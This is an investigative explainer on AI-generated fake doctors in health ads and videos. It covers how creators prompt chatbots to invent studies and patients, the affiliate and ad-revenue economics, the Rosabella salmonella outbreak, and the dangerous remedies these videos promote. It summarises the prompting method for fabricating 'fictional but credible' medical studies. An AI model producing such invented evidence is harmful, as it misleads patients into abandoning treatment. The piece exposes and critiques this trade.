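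The video makers first use a prompt to generate a frightening title that contains a number and mentions a worry such as memory loss or blood pressure. They then use a second prompt to generate a script to fit the title. Since the title isn't based on any research, the second prompt includes instructions to invent a "fictional but credible study" with a large number of older participants and a percentage difference. It also includes instructions to invent a patient with a name, an age and a background, and to have the narrator claim to have treated thousands of people.

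The prompts show that at least some makers ask for false references. Sumter had assumed the references were accidental, as false references in AI text often are, because language models sometimes state invented facts as if they were true.

Sumter can't prove that any particular channel used these prompts. His best clue comes from "Dr. Claire Whitmore", an AI-generated cardiac surgeon with more than 140,000 subscribers. The prompts give Margaret and Harold as sample patients, and Whitmore's 101 videos mention 281 patients, including 36 Margarets and 11 Harolds. But chatbots may often choose "Margaret" as a name for an older woman, even without these prompts. When Sumter asked ChatGPT 100 times to name a female doctor for a senior health channel, "Dr. Margaret Ellis" came up in 38 percent of the answers.

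The same test produced "Dr. Laura Bennett" 41 percent of the time and "Dr. Claire Whitmore" 7 percent. Sumter searched social media for the other most common names and found AI-generated doctors using each of them. Two channels with the same doctor's name may therefore belong to strangers who asked the same chatbot the same question.

### One idea, many videos

Makers can cheaply produce more versions of a successful video. According to 凤凰网科技's *社交媒体带货博主注意了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, some brands on TikTok Shop use AI to copy human affiliates' best-performing videos, and others put out hundreds of AI videos a month. This way, the brands don't have to pay people or send them samples.

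An executive at Third, a social media sales company, described testing ideas with AI and then giving the successful ones to real people, who usually do better. The appliance maker SharkNinja has reportedly banned its affiliates from using any AI content. Other companies care more about quantity, because a single ad is easy to miss among the about 10 million shoppable videos that TikTok has carried around shopping events such as Black Friday.

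Posting at this scale also takes many accounts. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers* describes Doublespeed, a startup that used more than 1,000 smartphones to run at least hundreds of AI-generated accounts. Many of their posts promoted products without the required ad disclosure. One account featured a young woman who claimed to be a student at the University of California, Los Angeles. According to IBTimes UK's *1,100 Phones, Zero Humans*, she regularly called the supplement industry fraudulent while recommending Rosabella's moringa, a powdered leaf.

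### Freelancers, teachers and an agency in China

Chang is an affiliate. DeMille described the men around Rosabella as "ex-dropshipping guys". Dropshippers sell goods online and have a supplier ship them directly to the customer, so these men were already used to selling products they never handled. DeMille thinks they chose supplements because the market has little oversight.

Other people earn money by selling courses and paid chat groups about AI channels. Sumter's impression, not based on a count, was that almost as many YouTubers were doing this as there were AI channels. The courses cover many subjects besides medicine, including baby animals, Bible stories and police footage, so a health channel may exist only because an instructor recommended health that month.

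Brazil has a similar trade. *TikTok's rewards program has incentivized a thriving marketplace*, a joint investigation by Indicator and the Brazilian fact-checkers Lupa, describes self-styled experts in "TikTok Dark", accounts that make money without showing their owner's face. These experts teach Brazilians to target viewers in the United States, Britain and Germany, where TikTok pays more for views. An American may therefore be getting health advice from someone who chose a US audience because it pays more. People also buy and sell American accounts, along with the tax documents needed to collect the money.

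The Chinese agency in the New York Times investigation works on a larger scale. It has 40 employees and hundreds of accounts, according to the narration of the Times video, which Kaur reproduces in *Your Wife Won't Recognise You*. The agency makes about 1,200 AI videos a day at a cost of about $10 each, or about $12,000 a day. If all 40 employees made videos for eight hours a day, each would finish one every 16 minutes, which leaves little time to check a medical claim.

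The agency makes ads for toys and electronics as well as supplements, and designs them to look American. Vivi Yi spoke to the Times about the business but wouldn't show any supplement ads, saying this would break her contract with the brands. She acknowledged that health products need extra caution on TikTok. It is unknown how many of the 1,200 videos feature doctors.

### The evidence for Vietnam

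Jonathan Jarry of McGill University's Office for Science and Society thinks many of the YouTube videos he examined came from content farms in Vietnam. A content farm produces cheap material in bulk to earn advertising money. Jarry wrote to five channels in English. Only Senior Power Daily replied, asking in Vietnamese, "What can we help each other develop?"

He also looked at the location details attached to videos from a dozen channels. Most had none, but most of the videos on one English-language channel were tagged "Hoa Ky", Vietnamese for "United States", and several French-language channels used the Vietnamese word for France. These tags are better evidence than map coordinates, which can be wrong or deliberately misleading, because someone who wants to look American has no reason to write "United States" in Vietnamese. But this evidence covers only a few channels, and one video from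 another fake doctor had coordinates in Lahore, Pakistan.

Maldita.es' *YouTube's fake doctors* (2026) gives a different picture, from a much larger collection of 1,046 channels with AI-generated medical content. The 717 channels that list a country list 54 between them, and Mexico, the United States, Brazil and Spain account for 42.3 percent. YouTube works out the country from information such as internet addresses and saved home addresses, so a channel run from Hanoi can appear to be in Texas. The same problem affects the Instagram accounts that Maldita.es studied, 52.8 percent of which appear to be based in the United States. These figures may reflect where the audience is more than where the makers are.

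### Companies that own the product

Josemaria Silvestrini, the 28-year-old owner of Modern Antidote, is unusually open about using avatars. His company is behind Melanskia, the Amish persona, and sells its drink mix for just under $50 a jar. The Star reports that Silvestrini studied chemistry at Williams College in Massachusetts and developed a recipe around sulforaphane, a compound found in broccoli and kale. A laboratory in California helps manufacture the mix. He runs the business from Shanghai while he finishes a master's degree.

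Silvestrini leaves the videos to more than three dozen independent creators, who promote the product through what look like personal accounts. He used AI to design the logo, packaging and website, which he says saved him tens of thousands of dollars compared with his previous business, a wellness drink. He claims the mix affects microplastics in the body but hasn't tested this. He plans to pay for a clinical study once he can afford one.

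Fake experts also advertise for much larger companies. In *The doctors weren't real. The €400 million business was*, Silverman (2026) traced ads for diet and health apps to Kilo grupė, a company in Vilnius, Lithuania. His team and six partner newsrooms analysed more than 30,000 ads on Meta's platforms and found over 70 invented doctors and health experts. The network behind the ads included Kilo's subsidiaries, its partners and companies it had invested in. Kilo reported revenue of €404.3 million in 2025 and spent more than €200 million on marketing.

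Those sums cover the whole business, so they don't show how much the fake doctors brought in. Not all the doctors were talking avatars. One ad showed a pencil drawing of a woman's stomach and cited a gynaecologist, "Dr. Miranda Harris". It linked to an article that quoted two more doctors and named a fourth as its author, and none of the four was real. Kilo's network could make its ads seem medically credible with just a name and a quotation, as advertisers could long before AI video. Meta showed the sampled ads more than 400 million times in the European Union in a year.

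Smaller operators have also moved into apps. *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products* (Dupré, 2026) describes TikTok posts for an app that reminds people to take weight-loss injections. The women in these posts cry over supportive messages from invented relatives. They are presented as patients rather than doctors, but the maker has again chosen characters to match the customers.

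### How Rosabella organised its creators

The brand Rosabella, whose moringa capsules US health authorities linked to a salmonella outbreak in 2026, paid a large group of people commission to make videos. A competitor, Humann, alleges in a lawsuit that Rosabella used a private channel on Discord, a group-chat service, to coach them in making AI ads, many with fake doctors. Rosabella's own recruitment material supports part of this account.

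A man using the name Luca Washenko boasted in a video on Whop, a site that sells online courses, that "we paid out over $400,000 last month to creators". He called himself one of the lead coaches on the Rosabella server, and 404 Media identified him as the company's founder. He had become known for selling caffeine vapes on TikTok. At a gathering for creators, Washenko called Chang onto the stage and gave him a Rolex.

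Washenko's company, MNY Ventures, also advertised for an AI video editor on a LinkedIn page under Rosabella's name. The editor would have to make ten "high-quality AI videos per day" from preset scripts. That is a third of the Chinese agency's average and adds up to more than 200 videos a month.

For an earlier 404 Media story about Doublespeed, Rosabella denied using Doublespeed or "any AI-generated accounts" to advertise its products on TikTok or anywhere else. It attributed its popularity on TikTok to real customers and creators. In 2026, someone at Rosabella told 404 Media that it had no active affiliate programme. Rosabella's parent company, Ambrosia Brands, argues in court that Humann hasn't shown that Ambrosia caused other people to make the videos.

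The denial can be read narrowly. If freelancers own the accounts, Rosabella could say that it doesn't use AI accounts and still pay commission on what those accounts sell. But the denial is hard to reconcile with a job advert for AI videos in bulk, or with the founder celebrating a man who teaches the method. How far the company directed the content and whether it asked for fake doctors remain in dispute.

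Commission deals suit brands well because creators cover the cost of videos that fail, and the brand pays only for sales. The brand can also blame an independent creator when a video makes an illegal claim.

### The case for an artificial spokesperson

Makers mostly defend avatars by citing cost and choice. Silvestrini calls AI "a game changer" and says avatars let him bring new ideas into his marketing. One Amazon reviewer called his company's product an "AI SCAM". Silvestrini later told the New York Times that his company takes customers' dislike of avatars seriously and is thinking about how to change "as norms develop around this".

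A better argument for him is that an avatar reading a list of ingredients isn't obviously worse than an actor doing the same. Advertisers have long hired actors, and few people think the smiling family in a cereal commercial is a real family.

The argument fails when the avatar claims experience or expertise. *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice*, an August 2026 article in MediaPost, quotes a vice president of the National Advertising Division, which reviews ads for the US advertising industry, as saying that an avatar "cannot have used a product and experienced its benefits". It cannot have treated patients either. An actor who claimed in an ad to have cured thousands of people would also be lying, but the company would have to find someone willing to say it on camera.

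Some makers add disclaimers. "Dr" Richard Ben promises in a YouTube thumbnail that cancer will vanish within 24 hours, but tells viewers in the small print to consult a registered doctor. The channel also calls him "the number one oncologist", which makes the disclaimer less convincing. The same disclaimer appears on other channels in languages from Korean to Dutch, according to Maldita.es.

### What a sale is worth

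AI profiles on Instagram mainly try to sell products. Of the 250 that Maldita.es examined, 56.4 percent sent viewers to supplements, mostly on Amazon, where the operators may earn affiliate commission. Another 30.8 percent promoted books or PDFs, and only 12 percent had no links. Full Fact found deepfake videos of academics that also directed viewers to a link in the account's profile, which led to the supplement seller Wellness Nest.

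Small commissions can cover the cost of a video after a few sales. One of the Instagram personas, an elderly farmer called Roy Bennet, promotes a $49 beetroot supplement. TikTok Shop commissions range from 5 to 20 percent, according to a guide from FluxNote, a company that markets to creators, though this isn't an official figure. At an illustrative rate of 10 percent, each sale would earn $4.90, and three sales would repay a $10 video. It would take five sales at 5 percent and two at 20 percent.

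The table applies the same calculation to Chang's claim of $67,420 from 1.3 million views. The calculation assumes the whole amount was commission, the product cost $49, and nobody returned it.

| Commission | Earned per sale | Sales to repay a $10 video | Sales to earn $67,420 | Share of views that led to a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.45 | 5 | about 27,500 | 1 in 47 |
| 10% | $4.90 | 3 | about 13,800 | 1 in 94 |
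| 20% | $9.80 | 2 | about 6,900 | 1 in 189 |

Even one sale for every 189 views seems high for an ad that people come across while scrolling. Chang may have had a higher commission or a more expensive product. People in this trade also often quote sales as if they were earnings, so the $67,420 may be the value of the goods sold and not his share. In that case, about 1,380 people would have bought a $49 product, one for every 945 views, and a 10 percent commission would have been $6,742.

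The claim also needs caution because people use boasts like this to advertise courses and recruit new affiliates, so they benefit from a large number whether or not it's typical. Several of the YouTube videos about Rosabella disappeared after 404 Media asked for comment, which makes the claims harder to check.

If Rosabella did pay creators $400,000 in a month, as Washenko claimed, the earnings from Chang's video alone would equal roughly 17 percent of a month's payments. That is possible only if a few people earned most of the money. Washenko's claim that individual creators had made more than $300,000 suggests they did. He didn't say how many creators shared the $400,000, so his figure doesn't show what an ordinary creator earned.

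The business works even if Chang exaggerated tenfold, because a commission of $6,742 would pay for 674 videos at $10 each. The Chinese agency would need about 2,450 sales a day at $4.90 each to cover its $12,000 daily cost. That is roughly two sales per video, though nearly all of them could come from a handful of videos. The low cost explains the hundreds of near-identical ads better than any theory about what persuades viewers, since posting a $10 video is cheaper than working out whether it will sell.

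### E-books and other small charges

The maker of an e-book can keep most of the price, because there is nothing to manufacture or ship and AI can write the text. Maldita.es found guides on Facebook priced between €4.99 and €24.99. Dr. Claire Whitmore's book costs $89. It tells readers with signs of heart failure to turn at once to Chapter 6, but Sumter found that the book has no Chapter 6.

Many accounts, like "Dr Alejandro Gómez", don't link to the book but promise to send it to anyone who comments with a keyword. When Maldita.es tried this with two Instagram profiles, both replied asking the team to click on a link but didn't include one. The sale may have failed, but the comments still count as engagement, which can bring a video more viewers.

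A few operators use methods closer to ordinary fraud. Some Facebook profiles led to sites that asked for a phone number and mentioned in small print that text messages cost €1.45 each. Maldita.es warned that entering a number could sign people up for a paid service without their knowledge. "Grandma Candelaria", who sells household advice, asked for bank details.

Some YouTube channels with fake doctors also sell memberships. The Spanish-language channel "remediosincreibles", which has more than 1.6 million subscribers, charges between €1.99 and €24.99 a month. Others ask for donations through Buy Me a Coffee, a site for tipping creators.

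### Payment for views

A maker can also earn money without selling anything. YouTube shares advertising income with channel owners, and Sumter says medical videos can earn as much as $10 to $20 per thousand views. Dr. Claire's channel had 7 million views in its first six months. At those rates, it would have earned $70,000 to $140,000. This is an upper estimate, and Sumter didn't see the channel's accounts.

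TikTok's equivalent is the Creator Rewards Program. According to TikTok's *Introducing the New Creator Rewards Program* (2024), a creator must be at least 18 and have 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days. Only original videos longer than a minute earn money. Payment depends on originality, watch time, likes, comments and shares, and whether the video matches popular searches. Rewarding matches with popular searches gives creators a reason to make videos for terms like "health tips".

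TikTok's Creator Rewards Program pays far less than Chang claimed to earn from commission. Backstage's *6 Ways to Cash in With TikTok's Creator Rewards Program* cites an estimate of $0.40 to $1.00 or more per thousand views, and TikTok counts only views from the For You feed that last more than five seconds. If all of Chang's 1.3 million views had qualified, he would have earned between $520 and $1,300 at those rates. A $10 video would need 10,000 to 25,000 qualifying views to pay for itself.

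An operator interviewed for Maldita.es' *TikTok polarization industry* (2026) similarly estimated an income of $1,000 to $1,500 a month. This person ran at least three accounts that posted AI videos of political protests, not health advice. At the rates above, earning that much would take between 1 million and almost 4 million qualifying views a month. That is a believable but modest income for someone who posts constantly.

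Earning money may also be getting harder. IBTimes UK's *TikTok Creators' Rewards Programme Faces Drastic Pay Reductions* reports complaints from creators in 2026 that their payments had collapsed. Storrito, which sells a scheduling tool for Instagram, says that TikTok excludes fully AI-generated videos from the programme. TikTok's 2024 announcement contains no such rule, although a copied script read by an avatar seems unlikely to count as "original". It is unknown how much TikTok has paid the makers of fake doctor videos.

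### Accounts that sell nothing yet

Most of the 18 TikTok accounts that Science Feedback found in February 2026 weren't openly selling anything. Most had several hundred thousand followers, and two videos from one account, "healthvibes888", had more than 14 million views between them. The accounts rarely disclosed that they used AI.

Science Feedback suggested that the operators were building an audience to make money from later. The videos it analysed ran for more than a minute, and several accounts had many times the 10,000 followers that Creator Rewards requires. At the estimated rates, 14 million views would be worth $5,600 to $14,000. But Science Feedback had no evidence that any of the accounts had joined the programme, only that they could have been eligible.

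An operator can also sell the account itself. The protest-video operator told Maldita.es that a popular topic could bring in 50,000 followers in three or four days, and the price of an account rises with its following. Websites such as FameSwap list accounts for sale by follower count. The Maldita.es investigation was about politics, but it also found people using the same approach with health, tarot, babies and animals, and some accounts switched between subjects.

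The buyer gets an audience that followed a fake doctor, and might then use the account to promote supplements, a financial scam or political messages. After Science Feedback reported the accounts, TikTok removed those that broke its impersonation rule, so nobody outside the company can now see what their owners would have done with them.

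## What do the fake doctors claim, and what harm has been shown?

The makers choose claims that attract viewers, so dangerous advice and silly advice turn up in the same feeds. "Mary Fisher", supposedly a 99-year-old Amish woman, claims that holding an ice cube against the arch of the foot for three seconds stops a migraine. "Felipe Nutrition", whose profile mentions cardiology, offers a drink to replace diabetes medication. Maldita.es recorded 3.6 million views for the migraine video and 3.1 million for the diabetes video, so view counts are a poor measure of danger. The danger depends more on whether a viewer who believes the claim would give up a treatment that works.

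### Claims that replace treatment

Felipe's drink contains cinnamon, vinegar, lemon and turmeric. He claims that after three weeks of drinking it on an empty stomach, viewers "don't have to spend thousands of dollars on insulin or metformin". He also promotes a $39.99 yerba mate product that supposedly makes the drink up to ten times as effective.

Giving up insulin is the more urgent danger. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, and without injections they can develop ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can kill within days. Someone who stops taking metformin, a tablet for type 2 diabetes, may feel fine for months and could easily conclude that the drink is working, even as high blood sugar damages their eyes, kidneys and nerves.

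The claim about turmeric has some basis. Curcumin, its best-known compound, has modestly lowered blood sugar in small, mostly short trials. But the trials generally used concentrated extracts, and turmeric powder is only about 3 percent curcumin. Getting a gram of curcumin a day, a fairly typical trial dose, would take more than 30 grams of powder, or about ten teaspoons. Many participants also kept taking their usual diabetes drugs, so the results support studying curcumin as an addition to treatment but don't justify stopping insulin.

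The avatars that Science Feedback found on TikTok made a weaker claim, that turmeric lowers high blood sugar. According to The Next Web, the avatars also claimed that raw cacao and beetroot "unclog your arteries". Beetroot juice can lower blood pressure slightly for a while, because the body turns its nitrate into a gas that widens blood vessels. Widening the vessels doesn't remove the fatty deposits in their walls.

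The New York Times found an ad claiming that Sculptique, an herbal supplement, treated stage 3 kidney disease better than medication. In Kaur's transcript, the ad begins, "We gave 100 people with Stage 3 kidney disease one bottle of Sculptique". At stage 3, the kidneys have lost much of their function, often without symptoms, and further decline usually takes years. A bottle of supplements typically lasts about a month. Kidney test results can rise and fall over a month without treatment, so even a genuine experiment couldn't show that the supplement worked without a comparison group. Large trials with comparison groups support using several drugs to slow the decline, including some blood pressure medicines. Herbal supplements carry an extra risk for these patients, because damaged kidneys may clear the ingredients poorly and a few herbs are toxic to kidneys.

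In a video with 1.1 million views, "Dr. Claire Whitmore", the YouTube cardiac surgeon, argues that high blood pressure is good for older people. Sumter looked up the four studies cited in the video and found that three don't exist. The fourth is SPRINT, a trial of nearly 10,000 people whose results contradict the video. Aiming for a systolic pressure (the higher number in a blood pressure reading) of 120 instead of 140 cut deaths among participants aged 75 and over by about a third.

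SPRINT doesn't settle the right target for everyone. It excluded people with diabetes or a previous stroke, and doctors still debate how intensively to treat very frail patients. The video doesn't discuss that debate. It briefly tells viewers to consult their doctor, then suggests finding another if the doctor won't agree to a higher target. Across 101 of the channel's videos, Sumter could match only 28 of 235 citations to a real source, though some of the rest gave too little detail to check.

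On Facebook, a fake doctor called "Dr Alejandro Gómez" claims that four fruits "starve cancer cells". Others claim that coffee can "stop cancer", that turmeric can "destroy colon cancer" and that soursop, a tropical fruit, can cure cancer. Maldita.es found no evidence for any of these claims.

Many tumours consume a lot of glucose, which is the basis for the idea of starving cancer. But healthy cells need glucose too, and the body keeps its level in the blood fairly steady whatever a person eats. Fruit also contains sugar. Turmeric and soursop extracts have killed cancer cells in laboratory dishes, but so have many substances that fail as medicines because they never reach the tumour in a sufficient dose or because they also harm healthy tissue. Patients who use alternative remedies *instead of* effective cancer treatment are more likely to die. Eating the fruit while continuing chemotherapy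 probably does very little harm.

Maldita.es also lists as unsupported the claim that Ozempic, a diabetes drug that many people take to lose weight, is linked to "aggressive thyroid cancer". The drug's US label carries a warning about thyroid tumours because the drug caused them in rodents, and it's unknown whether it causes them in humans. Saying that there is no evidence at all would therefore go slightly too far, but the fake doctors present an open question as an established danger, which could scare patients off a useful drug.

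### Peroxide in the ear and cola on a mole

Some advice is risky even for viewers who keep taking their prescribed drugs. In a video with more than 6.5 million views, "Emilio Vega" pours coconut oil and hydrogen peroxide into an ear and promises to unblock it in five minutes. Pharmacies do sell peroxide drops to loosen earwax, but according to their instructions, people with a perforated eardrum should not use them, because the liquid can get into the middle ear and cause pain or infection. The foam in Vega's video looks impressive, but peroxide fizzes because it gives off oxygen, which it can do without clearing a blockage.

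Damage to the inner ear can cause sudden hearing loss that also makes the ear feel blocked, even when there is no wax in it. Steroid treatment works best when it starts within about two weeks, so someone who spends those weeks on home remedies may lose the chance to recover their hearing. The peroxide in "Dr. John Valentine's" foot bath can irritate skin, and people whose feet are numb from diabetes may not notice an injury.

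"Mama Zola Njeri", an invented African grandmother, tells her 101,100 followers to remove moles with cola. Cola probably won't do much to the skin, but someone whose mole is a melanoma could spend months trying it before seeing a doctor. Surgeons can usually cure this skin cancer if they remove it early.

A few of the beauty tips do minor damage. For example, some of the Facebook personas recommend brushing teeth with bicarbonate of soda, coconut and lemon, but the acid in lemon juice softens tooth enamel, which doesn't grow back.

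### Useless but mostly harmless

"Ming San" recommends putting cabbage in the socks for pain, in a video with 2.2 million views, and "Sofía Salud en Casa" recommends onion slices on the soles of the feet to draw out toxins. Neither is likely to harm anyone. 澎湃新闻 reports that some commenters had tried Sofía's remedies, which is weak but useful evidence that the videos can change what people do.

In other TikTok videos, AI-generated doctors falsely warned that microwaving food in plastic, using deodorant or sleeping next to a phone could cause cancer. Cancer Research UK, a British charity, has refuted all three claims, according to pslhub. Viewers who believe them may worry needlessly, but they won't forgo treatment as a result.

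Whether a tip is harmless can also depend on who follows it. "Nonna Sofia", a Sardinian grandmother, calls three meals a day a scam and credits fasting for Sardinians' long lives. Most healthy adults can skip lunch, but someone who has taken insulin can pass out from low blood sugar if they do, and the video doesn't distinguish between them.

### Why the same conditions keep appearing

The fake doctors often talk about diabetes, menopause, joint pain, weight and cancer, partly because makers pick subjects that suit an older audience, regardless of whether a remedy exists. The title prompts that Sumter collected suggest memory loss, blood pressure, muscle loss, joints and cholesterol as subjects.

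Most of these conditions also suit repeat sales because they are common and last for years, and doctors can often control them but seldom cure them. Joint pain and menopausal symptoms also come and go. People tend to buy a remedy when they feel worst, and symptoms at their worst usually ease somewhat whatever the person takes, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. The buyer then credits the capsules. This is one reason why a satisfied customer is poor evidence that a remedy works, and why a trial needs a placebo group.

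Menopause symptoms vary so much that a seller can make one up. A deepfake that Full Fact examined promoted a supplement by talking about "thermometer leg", a supposed menopause symptom. Invented doctors in the Kilo grupė network, which Silverman investigated, advertised a diet app with an article about flipping a "cortisol switch" to melt menopausal fat. "Holistic Zora" claims that a $29 supplement reduces back fat by lowering cortisol, a hormone that the body releases under stress. People with Cushing's syndrome, a rare disorder that involves far too much cortisol, do gain fat on the upper back, but that doesn't mean that lowering a normal cortisol level will remove ordinary fat.

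Weight loss has an obvious market. A former marketing employee told Silverman that Kilo's diet products made customers promises that were "simply impossible".

Cancer fits the pattern less well, because tumours rarely improve by themselves. Fear of cancer and chemotherapy may be enough to attract an audience, and an account that earns money from views or a €10 e-book can profit even if the patient never comes back.

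### Salmonella in the capsules

The best-documented illnesses connected with this trade were salmonella infections. On February 6, 2026, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, alerted the FDA to a cluster of them. A week later, Ambrosia Brands recalled 52 lots of its Rosabella moringa capsules. CDC's *Investigation Update* (2026) gives a final count of ten people in eight states who fell ill between September 26, 2025, and January 8, 2026. Three went to hospital, and nobody died. The patients were 61 to 78 years old, and nine of them were women.

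The true number was probably much higher, since many people recover from salmonella without getting tested. The count also covers only the United States, but FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of Extensively Drug-Resistant Salmonella* (2026) lists nearly 80 other countries and territories where customers bought the recalled capsules.

The evidence against the capsules is strong. Of the eight patients officials interviewed, seven had taken Rosabella. Indiana's health department then found the same strain of salmonella in unopened capsules from a patient's home. This was the only positive result among 22 samples, according to FDA's *Salmonella Newport and Salmonella Kentucky/Moringa Leaf/Feb 2026* (2026), but the patient could not have contaminated capsules that were still unopened. Investigators never found the original source. Inspectors recorded ten problems at one facility, including poor sanitation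 and faults in ingredient testing, and another firm refused to let them in.

These infections were also unusually difficult to treat. Most people get over salmonella in four to seven days without antibiotics, but for those who need them, the bacteria in this outbreak resisted every drug that doctors commonly recommend. Eight of the ten patients had a strain with a gene called NDM-1. According to CDC's *Extensively Drug-Resistant Salmonella Outbreak Linked to Moringa Powder Capsules*, this gene may also make the bacteria resistant to carbapenems, which doctors usually reserve for infections that other antibiotics can't cure.

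But the contamination was a fault in the product, and a fake doctor could at most have helped to sell it. In *Moringa and Salmonella*, the food-poisoning lawyer Marler (2026) counts five outbreaks from moringa leaf powder, with 219 confirmed illnesses in total. The first began in 2015, years before anyone was making AI-generated doctors. The largest, which involved other brands, made 131 people ill in 38 states, according to Food Safety News' *Outbreak traced to moringa leaf powder declared over* (2026).

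Selling a contaminated product to more people still makes more people ill. Ambrosia sold the capsules on TikTok Shop, among other places, and its competitor Humann alleges that affiliates promoted them with fake doctors. If those videos had produced a fifth of the sales, they would have contributed to about two of the ten illnesses. The real share is unknown, and neither agency reports which ads the patients had seen. The patients resemble the older women whom the Times described as the targets of AI ads, but ten patients are too few to show whom the ads reached, and older people are more likely to become ill enough to need a test.

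### One buyer and several commenters

Pamela Wundrow, the 71-year-old retired truck driver whom the Times profiled, has health problems related to autoimmune disease. She ordered Rosabella for her joints, inflammation and fatigue after seeing Facebook ads for moringa. She had taken it daily for months when she learned of the recall. She had no symptoms of salmonella, but her health got worse while she was taking the capsules. "Was this part of it? I don't know," she told the Times, adding that she didn't see how anyone could prove it.

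She's right to be cautious. Autoimmune diseases can flare up on their own, and a recall doesn't show that every bottle contained bacteria. It's also unclear whether a fake doctor sold her the capsules. Kaur's transcript doesn't describe who appeared in the ads that persuaded her, and EMARKETER mentions only a "misleading Facebook endorsement". Her case is good evidence that Facebook ads can lead a sick person to buy a supplement. Moringa leaves are nutritious, and Marler cites a 2025 review of eight trials in which moringa increased breast milk, but that doesn't show it would help a 71-year-old with sore joints.

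The clearest account of someone changing their treatment comes from comments on Dr. Claire Whitmore's channel. In May 2026, a 72-year-old man with diabetes thanked the avatar for a video about a natural remedy for high blood pressure. A month later, he wrote that his wife and children thought he was overdoing it, and that he planned to stop his heart medication in secret. In his last comment, he said he had halved his blood pressure drugs and stopped taking statins, which lower cholesterol, and that his doctor had found out and wasn't happy.

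If this is true, a fake doctor helped to persuade a man at high risk of heart disease to stop taking drugs that protected him against it. The case still doesn't show that he became ill as a result. Statins and blood pressure drugs prevent some heart attacks and strokes, but many people who stop taking them will never have one, and some who continue will. If a thousand such patients stopped, doctors could expect more heart attacks among them but couldn't tell which ones stopping had caused.

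Sumter went through 15,000 comments and quotes eight from other entries. One commenter wrote, "I quit taking my statins". Another had a stroke in December and refuses to take a statin. But people who already distrust drugs may be more likely to look for a channel like this, so this commenter may have decided against statins before finding it. A third began chewing two cloves a day on February 12 and had a minor stroke on February 24. This doesn't show that the cloves caused the stroke, especially as the commenter had apparently had one before.

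Nobody has verified these stories, and Sumter doesn't count how many commenters report stopping a medicine. He considers it "reasonable to suspect" real harm, which seems fair, since with millions of views it would be surprising if nobody had followed the advice and suffered for it. But we can't tell from this even roughly how many people have been harmed.

Financial loss is easier to establish than harm to health. Customers of the Kilo network in North America and Europe complained about misleading subscription charges and ineffective products. In the United States, the Better Business Bureau, which collects consumer complaints, has received hundreds about Ambrosia in three years. Not all these customers will have seen a fake doctor, but those who did and bought a useless product lost money.

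### What doctors report

Frankie Swords, national medical director of NHS England, which runs the country's public health service, said many clinicians "are reporting an increasing number of patients who feel worried and ..." by false advice. Emma Runswick of the British Medical Association, which represents doctors, warned of AI accounts that "peddle medical myths and promote so-called miracle cures".

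Clinicians hear from patients who wouldn't comment on YouTube, so their reports deserve some weight. But Swords gave no figures and didn't separate patients who had watched an AI doctor from those misled by a human influencer or a relative. Worry and confusion are real harms, though much less serious than a missed cancer.

Some warnings concern the fraud itself. In January 2026, Guy's and St Thomas', a hospital trust in London, warned patients about videos that appeared to show its doctors endorsing weight-loss patches. *Hospital warns of AI-generated videos falsely showing doctors endorsing weight loss products* (Pye, 2026) reports that the trust checked the names and found no such doctors on its staff. The World Medical Association, a confederation of national doctors' associations, told Silverman's team that it was "deeply concerned" by fake doctors. Both organisations have good reason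 to expect injuries, but these warnings don't document any.

### How somebody could measure the harm

Researchers have barely begun to study whether fake AI-generated doctors injure people. In *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) found "a significant dearth of evidence" connecting AI-generated misinformation, including medical deepfakes, with lasting changes in behaviour or clinical harm. They treat the spread of false content, belief in it, changes in behaviour and clinical harm as separate outcomes, and warn against assuming that one leads to the next.

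The review by Baydili and colleagues is the best current basis for saying that no known study counts the illnesses or deaths caused by videos of fake AI-generated doctors. Its search wasn't fully systematic, so it may have missed one. The review does describe a randomised study by Loomba and colleagues, in which misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines made people less willing to get vaccinated. But that experiment didn't test AI-generated doctors, and it measured people's intentions rather than whether they got vaccinated.

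A trial could test for harm by hiding the videos, since no ethics committee would let researchers show patients videos that tell them to stop insulin. TikTok or Meta could take a large group of consenting older users and remove fake doctors from the feeds of a randomly chosen half. Researchers would compare the two halves' pharmacy records to see who stopped collecting their statins, and later compare their hospital records. The obvious objection is that a platform able to find the fake doctors ought to remove them for everybody. If it can't do that all at once, it could remove them for different users in a random order over several months and compare those already protected with those still waiting.

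The trial would have to be large. If 20 percent of people on statins stop within a year anyway, and fake doctors raise this to 21 percent, the trial would need about 25,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. If only one user in ten sees the videos, the difference shrinks to a tenth of a percentage point, and each group would need about 2.5 million people. Recruiting only people who already watch a lot of health videos would reduce the number needed.

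A case-control study would be cheaper. Researchers would find people who went to hospital after they stopped taking a prescribed drug, along with similar patients who had kept taking theirs, and ask both groups to share their viewing histories. Viewing histories would be more reliable than memories, because someone who has just had a stroke may look for something to blame. If the first group had watched many more fake doctors, that would suggest that the videos contributed, but it wouldn't prove it, because distrust of medicine can lead people both to watch the videos and to stop taking their drugs.

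In the Rosabella outbreak, health officials asked patients what they had eaten in the week before they fell ill. Officials could also ask where patients first saw a supplement advertised and who recommended it. Answers from eight interviews wouldn't measure the national harm, but they might have shown whether any of these infections began with a fake doctor's advice.

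## Why do viewers believe them?

People judge a health claim partly by who seems to be making it. Psychologists call this source credibility, and it depends on whether the speaker seems honest and knowledgeable about the subject. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which people rated news items as more truthful when they came from a reputable source.

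Trusting a speaker because they are a doctor is usually sensible. Most people can't check for themselves whether beetroot unclogs arteries, but they can consider whether the person saying so is a doctor, who is more likely than a stranger to be right. MLO's *Most older adults don’t trust AI-generated health information* reports a poll of Americans aged 50 and over. Among those who had recently got health information in person, more than 70 percent rated health professionals as very trustworthy. Most of those polled distrusted health information from AI. A fake AI doctor presents AI-generated information as a doctor's advice, so people who trust doctors and distrust AI may end up believing the kind of information they meant to avoid.

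A monk or an Amish grandmother relies more on seeming honest than a fake doctor does. The audience for such characters may be growing, because Americans' trust in doctors' ethics has fallen by 14 percentage points since 2021, according to Gallup figures that Osmonbekov (2026) cites in *Half of U.S. adults under 50 get health information from influencers*.

### "Dr." in front of a name

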